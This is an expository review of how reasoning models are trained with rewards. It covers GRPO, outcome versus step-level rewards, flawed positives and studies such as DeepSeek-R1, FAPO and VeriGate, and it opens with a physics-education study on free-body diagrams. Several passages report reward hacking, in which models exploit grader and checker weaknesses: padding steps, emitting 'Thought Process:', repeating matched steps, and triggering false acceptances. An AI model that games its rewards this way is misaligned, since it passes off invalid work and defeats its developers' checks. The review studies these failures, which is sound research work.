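Dan's box: T₁ = T₂ + f = 120 N.

The shortcut is to treat Dan's and Rex's boxes as a single object with a mass of 60 kg. The rope between them is now inside the object, so it can be ignored. The rope from Liz's box only has to balance the total friction:

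T₁ = 0.2 × 60 × 10 = 120 N.

Almost all the students drew some kind of force diagram, whether or not the handout told them to. But 94% of the students who got the instruction drew only separate boxes, compared with 55% of the others. They were also significantly less likely to use the shortcut, on this problem and on a similar one about two cars on a ramp. Kuo, Hallinen and Conlin call the decrease small. Their statistics imply that the drop was at most about 20 percentage points on the first problem and 30 on the second.

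On the train problem, 73% of the students who used the shortcut got the right answer, compared with 48% of those who analysed the boxes separately. On the ramp problem, the figures were 74% and 63%, which was not a significant difference. Students chose their own method, so the shortcut may have done better partly because stronger students were more likely to see it. The shortcut also carries its own risk of finding the pull of the wrong rope, which caused five of the nine errors made with it, according to a 2017 version of the study by Kuo, Hallinen and Conlin.

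Andrew Heckler found a similar effect in 2010 among science and engineering students. Students who weren't given the instruction were also more likely to get the right answer. This is better evidence that the instruction itself can reduce accuracy, because it compares students by what they were told to do rather than by the method they chose.

The instruction also affected how students judged other people's work. Kuo, Hallinen and Conlin showed students an informal but correct solution to a problem in which two sisters push a box in opposite directions, with forces of 480 N and 340 N. The box does not move, and the task is to find its minimum mass. The solution subtracted the sisters' forces to get 140 N, then balanced that against friction. Students whose version of the problem asked for a free-body diagram rated this solution 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. Some objected that the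 net force on a box at rest must be zero, although the solution used 140 N only for the sisters' combined push.

Marks could strengthen these effects, because students would lose credit for skipping a required diagram, but the experiments did not test this. Kuo, Hallinen and Conlin suggest testing whether asking for any helpful diagram would keep the benefits of drawing without steering students towards one method.

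## What do models learn when only the final answer is rewarded?

Models rewarded only for correct answers learn to answer correctly more often, and on some hard mathematics tests their reasoning is also valid more often. But many of the correct answers still depend on invalid steps.

### How does GRPO turn marks into training?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each one earns a reward of 1 or 0. Like the simple update described earlier, GRPO makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. It also divides the difference by the standard deviation:

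advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two solutions in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are

correct: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each correct one if seven were. GRPO therefore reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare.

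If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even if one solution was sound until the last line. It also learns nothing when all eight solutions are correct.

Groups without a single success are common on hard problems. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, give the probability that a group of G solutions contains at least one success as

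1 − (1 − p)^G,

where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If p is 1%, a group of eight contains a success only 8% of the time, and a group of 16 only 15% of the time. When a whole group fails, Lu and colleagues have a second model write a report on the mistakes in each solution. The first model tries again with the report in front of it, and they train it on any successful new solution as if it had written that solution unaided.

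GRPO also gives every token in a solution the same advantage. Suppose a group of eight solutions to the falling-stone exercise includes one sound solution, one that uses Ana's wrong equation (d = gt), and six that use the right equation but leave the time unsquared, as Ben did. Only the first two reach the correct answer, so each has an advantage of +1.73, while the other six have about −0.58 each. The advantages of the seven solutions with the right equation add up to about −1.73, so the update makes the right equation less likely and the wrong one more likely.

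Problems with other fall times would steer the model away from Ana's equation, which gives wrong answers on them. Outcome rewards can teach valid methods if the problems are varied enough for bad methods to fail. But they would never correct two mistakes that always cancel, as in solution D.

### Why did DeepSeek reward only answers?

The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized this approach with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on two reasoning models. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions beforehand. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned rewards for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format.

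In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they did not want to constrain the reasoning because human-defined patterns might limit what the model could discover. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the hope that a model rewarded for answers will learn the intermediate steps by itself.

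Training with rewards for correct final answers raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with numerical answers, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although neither behavior was directly rewarded.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs), and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for setting them aside. First, a single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking, and retraining the PRM takes extra computing power. The company added that its failures did not prove that PRMs could not work.

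R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore first trained its second model, R1, on thousands of readable examples, and later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy. R1 was rewarded for how it wrote its reasoning, but not for whether the reasoning was valid.

Many other developers followed, but within a year DeepSeek was grading reasoning again. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) states that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning and that many proofs have no final answer to check. It reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious flaws.

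They trained a grader to give each proof 1 for a complete and rigorous argument, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. At first, the grader could earn its full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly, even if it invented the flaws. They then trained another model to check that the reported flaws were real. This raised the average quality of the grader's comments, as judged by that model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of its scores.

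Trained with this grader as its main source of reward, the new model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The grader reads the steps but gives the whole proof one score, so GRPO still can't reward good steps separately from bad ones.

### How common are flawed positives in training?

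*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had three models solve mathematics problems and used another model, Qwen3-32B, to look for errors in the solutions with correct answers. Qwen3-32B found errors in 20% to 40% of these solutions, depending on which model wrote them. In some, the model had guessed the answer or skipped steps.

The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training about 30% of the solutions that reached the correct answer had flawed reasoning. When the researchers gave these flawed solutions the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate on AIME 2024.

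Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed positives help early in training and may hold the model back later. Early on, the only correct answers in a GRPO group may come from two flawed solutions, and marking those wrong would leave the group with no signal. Once the model can write valid solutions, however, flawed ones still earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the valid ones.

Flawed-aware policy optimisation (FAPO) gives a reward of 1 to a valid solution with a correct answer, 0 to a flawed positive and −1 to a wrong answer. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average, as in these two groups of eight.

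| Solutions in the group | Advantage if valid | Advantage if flawed but correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 1 valid, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | 2.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Late: 5 valid, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

FAPO encourages flawed positives while wrong answers outnumber valid solutions, and automatically switches to discouraging them once valid solutions are more common.

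Running Qwen3-32B on every solution would have been too slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a much smaller model to detect flawed positives. They rewarded it for correctly classifying a solution as flawed or not, and reduced the reward if it placed the first error too far from where Qwen3-32B had found it. Using this detector added less than 20% to the training time.

The table compares two versions of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with outcome rewards alone and the other with FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test. Qwen3-32B judged which solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning.

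| Test | Accuracy, outcome rewards | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome rewards | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

FAPO improved accuracy on all three tests, but it barely reduced the flawed share on the multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. The researchers also checked by hand 20 solutions with correct answers from each model on each test. The number of flawed solutions fell from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024, from 1 to 0 on AIME 2025 and from 10 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond. These counts are consistent with an improvement, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

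The smaller model scored 32.1 without a penalty, 36.8 with the standard penalty and 39.6 with a harsher one, which began discouraging flawed positives when valid solutions were still only half as common as wrong answers. Flawed positives may therefore stop being useful before the standard version of FAPO starts discouraging them.

The researchers also tried rewarding the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, as subtractive grading may encourage students to do.

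### Do outcome rewards also improve reasoning?

Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the correct answer. Training with outcome rewards usually improves a model's first attempt. But if K is large enough, the original model often matches or overtakes the trained one. Some researchers concluded that this training only makes a model more likely to use correct reasoning it could already produce.

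Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the original model's correct answers come from bad reasoning. In one AIME problem, the corners of a rhombus ABCD lie on a given hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus.

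The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square. On this hyperbola, a square would have BD² = 960. But the model also put a corner in the wrong place, which halved its result to 480, the correct answer.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if its answer is correct and a judge also finds the reasoning correct and complete. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and four have the correct answer, but only one of those also has valid reasoning. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, 69 include a correct answer, so Pass@4 is 99%. Only 35 include the valid solution, so CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

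One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards. An AI judge checked each solution three times, and the study reported separate results for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. The researchers also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. By the AI judge's grading, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

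The advantage was less clear on two easier mathematics tests, where the original model could already solve most problems in a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a test with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. So better reasoning on competition mathematics may not carry over to physics.

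They also explain why outcome rewards should favour valid reasoning. As in the calculation for exam answers, let p be the share of valid solutions and g the probability that a flawed one has the correct answer. Let v be the same probability for a valid one. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

valid reasoning: (1 − p)(v − g) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(v − g) / σ.

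The average advantage is positive for valid reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning whenever v is greater than g. For example, if p = 0.3, v = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the averages are about 1.00 and −0.43.

These averages don't separate out the flawed positives. In the example, 41% of all solutions have the correct answer, and each of these gets an advantage of 1.20 whether or not its reasoning is valid. A shortcut therefore becomes more likely if it gives the correct answer more than 41% of the time. As the model improves, this threshold rises and training starts to discourage less reliable shortcuts, but it never discourages one that always works. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning if it leads to correct answers.

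### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The main findings are compatible. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 60%, and 30% of its correct solutions have flawed reasoning both before and after. Correct solutions with valid reasoning would rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and those with flawed reasoning (flawed positives) from 6% to 18%. Wen and colleagues would see a large gain in valid reasoning, while Ding and colleagues would see no change in the proportion of correct solutions that are flawed.

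The two teams disagree about whether training changes the share of correct solutions that have valid reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-32B, this share rose from the first steps and kept growing. Ding and colleagues saw almost no change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both teams trained on the same collection of mathematics problems, so the difference may come from the models or the judges.

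Model size could explain some of it. After training with outcome rewards alone, Ding and colleagues' own 32B model had flawed reasoning in only 11% to 16% of its correct AIME solutions. But these figures come from test problems and the smaller model's 30% comes from training problems, so they are not directly comparable.

The judges also had different instructions. Wen and colleagues asked theirs to look for missing steps and incomplete justifications as well as errors, so it could reject a correct but very brief solution, such as solution E. Some of the measured improvement may come from the trained model writing fuller solutions. Ding and colleagues asked their judge to find the first paragraph with an error, so it may have been less likely to flag omissions. Other judges they tested were too strict and flagged unsimplified fractions.

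Even in the more optimistic results, outcome rewards left many flaws in the reasoning. After 180 training steps, Wen and colleagues' model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. On harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with valid reasoning. Outcome rewards probably improve reasoning in mathematics, and FAPO's results suggest that penalising correct answers reached through flawed reasoning can improve it further.

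### What if the checker accepts a wrong answer?

A checker can also make the opposite mistake and reward a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors made by the programs and models that assign rewards. It points out that a flawed positive, meaning a correct answer with invalid reasoning, is an error only if the reward is supposed to measure valid reasoning rather than correct answers.

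In mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of accepted answers were correct. The checkers more often made the opposite error, rejecting 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, for example because of an unexpected format. Flawed positives are a much more common problem, making up 20% to 40% of solutions with correct answers.

However, marking a wrong answer right can do far more damage if the model learns how to produce that answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to the checker in arithmetic tasks. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers could stall training or ruin the model, while consistently rejecting certain correct answers had much the same effect as random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% when the word "python" triggered a false acceptance,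 compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

AI judges can have similar weaknesses. In one study in the review, a judge tended to approve responses that opened with a phrase suggesting reasoning would follow. A model trained against this judge wrote "Thought Process:" as its output 94% of the time.

Models don't always exploit a weak checker. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with either the original tests for each task, about three on average, or a separate set of about 105. In the main experiment, the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were genuinely wrong. Their share did not grow during training, and the models had made the same mistakes before it. The models had at most about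 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give a different result.

Flawed positives, which reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, can't make rewards rise while accuracy on the training problems falls. They do harm when a shortcut fails on a new problem or when someone relies on the written steps. An AI judge can look for flawed reasoning, but the model may learn to fool it too.

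FAPO limits this risk because its judge can only lower the reward for a correct answer. A flawed positive that fools the judge earns the same reward as it would under ordinary outcome training, and a wrong answer still earns −1. In Lu and colleagues' system, the judge decides the whole reward. It compares the model's reasoning with a full reference solution, which makes the judge more accurate but does not remove the incentive to fool it.

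## Does rewarding the steps train better reasoning models?

Step rewards are most useful on problems that a model never solves, because an answer check then gives it nothing to learn from. But a model trained only on the scores of a process reward model (PRM) often learns to raise those scores without solving more problems. Adding step scores to answer checks has worked better, though the gains over answer checks alone have usually been a few percentage points or less.

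### Similar answers, fewer flawed steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people check the working behind 200 correct answers from each version of the model to count the flawed positives.

One version learned from answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with correct answers, then repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one.

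| What the model learned from | Method of choosing the answer | Wrong answers | Flawed positives among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two versions gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but the one that imitated people produced far fewer flawed positives. The exact flawed-positive rates are uncertain. Those in the first two rows would be 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators had to find a fault, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough.

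Uesato and colleagues also tested step rewards, starting from the version that had learned by imitating human solutions. In one run, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one with the highest PRM score. In another, the researchers kept the best of 96 complete solutions according to an outcome reward model, which was trained only to predict whether the answer would be correct. Training on the PRM's choices gave 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% flawed positives. Training on the outcome reward model's choices gave 12.7% and 3.4%, so the step labels made no detectable difference.

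The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. A model can learn to check steps from answer labels only where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. That is mostly true of grade-school problems, but in ProcessBench about half of the solutions that reached the correct answer to the hardest Olympiad-level problems contained an error in their steps.

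### Choosing solutions with a PRM

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels, but they used reward models only to choose among a fixed model's solutions, not to train it to reason better.

That model, based on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems. A PRM trained on about 800,000 human step labels then picked one solution for each problem, and 78.2% of its picks had the correct answer. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from.

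The two reward models had learned from different data. Human labellers had mostly labelled convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these showed where the current PRM was mistaken. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Labels for each step worked best, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM, then whole-solution labels from an answer check. The PRM's advantage therefore seems to come both from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and from showing where a solution went wrong.

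The researchers also tested the large reward models on recent exams, including the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high school students take for college credit. Each reward model chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
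| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AMC mathematics contests | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

In physics, the PRM leads the outcome reward model by four questions. The consistent pattern across the exams is better evidence than the result on any one exam.

Lightman and colleagues argue that step supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a method they consider safer also performs better. Their results support this for choosing among solutions, but during training the model changes what it writes in response to the scores, so it can find weaknesses in the scoring that never show up in a fixed set of solutions. A hint of this problem appeared even without training. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices became slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong one that it scored highly. The PRM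 did not have this problem with 1,860 solutions, but training can explore many more.

### How much can answers teach in principle?

A teacher who has recorded only total marks can work out what each step was worth if enough solutions share steps. Suppose a solution with steps A and B scored 2, one with A and C scored 1, and one with B and C scored 1. Only A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 fit all three totals.

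Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their method fits step rewards to a fixed set of solutions with known totals, then trains on the fitted rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in predicting a new model's average reward is at most about

√(H³C / n),

where H is the number of steps in a solution and n is the number of solutions. C is the coverage coefficient. It compares how often the new model takes a step in a given situation with how often that happens in the data, and uses the largest such ratio. If solutions become twice as long, eight times as many of them are enough to keep the bound the same. The extra cost of having only totals therefore grows as a power of the length, not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of training probably comes from the algorithms and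 not from a basic shortage of information.

The theorem assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the true step rewards. An answer check does not provide that sum if the step rewards are meant to measure validity. For example, Ana's solution to the falling-stone exercise gets full marks from an answer check, although her only equation is wrong. The theorem therefore concerns learning to earn the outcome reward and does not guarantee valid reasoning.

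Coverage is also harder to achieve for language models. A robot can return to the same position by many routes, but a language model's state includes everything it has written so far. As Jia and colleagues note, when each token counts as a step, the data have to cover whole solutions. If a new model is 10% more likely to take each of 100 steps, it is about 13,800 times as likely to write the complete solution (1.1¹⁰⁰), and a C that large makes the guarantee weak.

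Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that outcome rewards are often enough even when a model generates its own attempts during training. They also construct an exception, a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially with d when only outcomes are rewarded. Step rewards can therefore be essential in principle, but the proof does not establish whether problems in mathematics or physics are like this one.

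### How models exploit step scores

Developers have to combine the step scores into a single reward, and a careless method can favour bad solutions. Suppose a sound solution has three steps, each scored 0.9, while a failed solution restates the problem in eight easy steps, each scored 0.95, and then makes a mistake scored 0.2. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the failed solution gets 7.8 and the sound one gets 2.7.

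Another option is to reward progress, which is the change in the chance of reaching the correct answer:

progress = chance after the step − chance before the step.

Suppose the chance starts at 50%. The sound solution raises it to 60%, 80% and then 100%. The failed solution leaves it at 50% for eight steps, until the mistake reduces it to zero.

| Reward | Sound solution | Failed solution |
|---|---|---|
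| Sum of the scores | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product of the scores | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Sum of the chances after each step | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Total progress | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both sums of levels reward padding, much as generous partial credit can reward students for writing down familiar equations. The lowest score and the product can't rise when a model adds steps, but using either as the reward may encourage the model to write too few steps.

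Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested the sum against a version of the lowest score. They trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' human labels and used it to train three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once.

One solution from training shows how this happened. The model began with three steps of preliminary thinking, which the PRM scored highly, and then made several calculation mistakes. When the scores are summed, each step gets credit for its own score plus all later ones. The first thinking step got +2.54, while the first wrong step got −1.07. Training therefore made thinking more likely and calculating less likely, until the model wrote only preliminary thoughts and never solved the problem.

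Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted version that depends mostly on the lowest scores. In the same solution, the first thinking step then got −0.14 and the first wrong step −0.32. Training now made every step less likely and reduced the likelihood of the first wrong step most. With this rule, PRM-based training performed about as well as training on answer checks and needed 30% as many training steps. The best model, trained on PRM scores and a small proportion of answer checks (about 10%), averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests.

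The new rule did not prevent every failure. Cheng and colleagues also describe models that learned to write a single step, or none, and they had to change how they calculated the baseline to prevent this. Some long, highly repetitive solutions also passed the answer check, and training on them could ruin a model within five updates.

Jia and colleagues proved that the strategy with the highest total progress reward is also the best for the original reward, whichever model supplies the chances, as long as the estimates are accurate. The gains and losses add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, so filler earns no reward. They also proved that rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse strategy, as the fourth row of the table illustrates.

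Progress rewards still favour flawed positives. Ana's wrong equation almost guarantees the right answer, so it earns almost all the available progress.

### More correct answers, less valid working

A program can score steps without a PRM if it has a reference solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried weighted mixtures of this reward and an answer check.

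The researchers measured accuracy on 1,319 problems. For 45 of these, they also checked whether the whole chain of reasoning was free of contradictions, invalid steps and unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
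| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

In the detailed results, step rewards produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. This contradicts the abstract, which reports that they improved both. The model wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. If a repeated calculation counts as a match each time, repetition can raise the score. For example, a solution with one matching step out of two scores 0.5, and copying the matching step three more times raises this to 0.8.

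The ten-point lead for step rewards is large, but each row comes from a single training run. Step rewards are also more frequent than answer rewards and give the model information from the reference solution about which intermediate numbers to calculate. The last number in that solution is usually the answer, so the step reward partly covers the outcome too.

Grading steps by matching them to a reference solution can also penalise a good alternative method. In the problem with three boxes tied together, a student who treats two boxes as one object never calculates the pull on the last box. A program that checked for that number would give the shortcut fewer marks than the standard method.

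The 90/10 mixture may be the most promising result in the table because it kept most of the accuracy gain and had the highest share of valid reasoning. But its advantage over the untrained model is only two solutions on a set of 45 problems.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

On hard problems, GRPO often has no correct answer to reinforce. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every sampled attempt on 45.6% of competition-style training problems. After one pass through the training data, the figure was still 39.9%.

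Their method, VeriGate, uses a PRM only for these groups. If some answers are right and others wrong, it applies ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, it adds each step's PRM score to the scores of the steps after it. It then subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals.

Suppose a group contains two wrong solutions to the falling-stone exercise. Ben recognises constant acceleration, writes the right equation and forgets to square the time. Another student, Dev, misreads the problem and never corrects the mistake. The PRM scores in the table are invented.

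| Step | PRM score | Score plus later scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben recognises constant acceleration | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Ben writes the right equation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Ben forgets to square the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.83 |
| Dev misreads the problem | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| Dev chooses a wrong equation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.66 |
| Dev calculates a wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.83 |

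A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these two solutions. VeriGate makes Ben's sound steps more likely and his mistake less likely, which is similar to how a physics teacher gives partial credit.

Agrawal and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy across the six.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
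|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Answer check | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The researchers report improvements of about 20% and 12% over answer checks, but these figures are averages of the relative gains on each test. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, on which the larger model solved three of 30 problems instead of two. With the smaller model, another answer-only algorithm, Dr. GRPO, reached 26.6%, just over one percentage point below VeriGate.

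The top row shows the risk of replacing answer checks with a PRM. In a test on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly during such training, but the number of correct answers barely changed. The trained model averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in its training and 0.03 from a different one, while VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both models solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so VeriGate's higher score from the second PRM did not mean more correct answers.

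VeriGate also adds up future scores, the practice that ruined training in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling all the totals in a group equally does not affect VeriGate, but this proof doesn't cover padding a single solution. If Ben wrote five more easy steps, each scored 0.9, the total for his first step would rise from 1.8 to 6.3. VeriGate's main protection probably comes from ignoring the PRM whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. Without that restriction, the smaller model's average fell to 21.7%, below ordinary GRPO.

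The quality of the PRM also matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* applied the same restriction with seven reward models and a stronger starting model, which averaged 59.2% before training. Training with answer checks alone raised the average to 63.0%. Four of the seven reward models produced lower averages than answer checks alone, and one of those four left the model slightly worse than before training. Two others beat answer checks by 0.3 points or less. Only RSP, the paper's own reward model, scored clearly higher, at 65.4%.

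RSP allows for a model that makes a mistake and later corrects it. At each step, it estimates the chance that the step breaks valid reasoning and the chance that it repairs invalid reasoning:

new chance of being valid = old chance × (1 − break) + (1 − old chance) × repair.

If a step has a 60% chance of breaking valid reasoning, the chance that the reasoning is valid falls from 1 to 0.4. If the next step has a 50% chance of repairing the damage and no chance of adding more, that chance rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Many PRMs learn from labels that stop at the first mistake or mark everything after it as wrong, so they may discourage useful corrections. Without the repair term, average accuracy after training dropped to 63.2%.

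RSP also learned from both kinds of label. Training it on step labels alone led to an average of 59.8%, compared with 61.6% for answer labels alone.

### Do the gains carry over to physics?

None of these experiments trained models on physics. The closest evidence comes from Minerva, the test with many physics problems. The table shows how VeriGate and RSP affected Minerva scores.

| Experiment | Answer checks only | With step scores |
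|---|---|---|
| VeriGate, 1.5B model | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| VeriGate, 7B model | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| RSP | 40.2% | 39.3% |

The results are mixed, and the strongest model got slightly worse. Better step rewards for mathematics may teach careful algebra without teaching a model to choose the right physical principle. A PRM trained on mathematics may also misjudge physical assumptions, such as whether energy is conserved. Lightman and colleagues' PRM did well on AP Physics questions, but that test only involved choosing among finished solutions.

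### Rewarding proofs and other long answers

Proofs often have no short answer to check, so developers need a way to grade the whole argument, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2. Intermediate marks, such as the 0.5 its grader could give, can help GRPO as step scores do, by distinguishing between incomplete solutions.

GRPO can also exaggerate those marks. Suppose two of eight proofs score 0.5 and the rest score 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the two incomplete proofs an advantage of 1.73, the same as if they had scored 1. If the grader gives half marks to a proof that deserves none, training on that group can reinforce the proof as strongly as if it were complete.

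Graders do make this kind of mistake. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade AI-written Olympiad proofs out of 7. It was good at separating correct proofs from incorrect ones but gave too many marks to weak and partly correct work, often crediting an incomplete outline. Its marks differed from human marks by an average of 2.3 points on one set of proofs and 1.8 on another. Giving every proof the average human mark would have reduced these errors to about 1.9 and 1.7.

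A grader that overscores every proof by the same amount would do no harm under GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average score. But overscoring particular kinds of proof can distort training. If a plausible-sounding outline scores nearly as high as real progress, training encourages the model to write more outlines.

Mahdavi and colleagues improved the grading by giving the model reference solutions. The model chose the reference solution closest to the proof, divided it into main steps, distributed the seven points among them, and graded the proof with this rubric. Its marks then agreed more closely with human marks. The researchers did not use these marks to train a model, so a model in training might still find ways to exploit the grading.

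A rubric can also consist of small programs that each reward one feature of the text. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) asked an AI model to write 50 such programs for grade-school problems. They added each program to a fixed set of rewards for the answer and its format, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the combined rewards, and used the scores to guide the next batch of programs.

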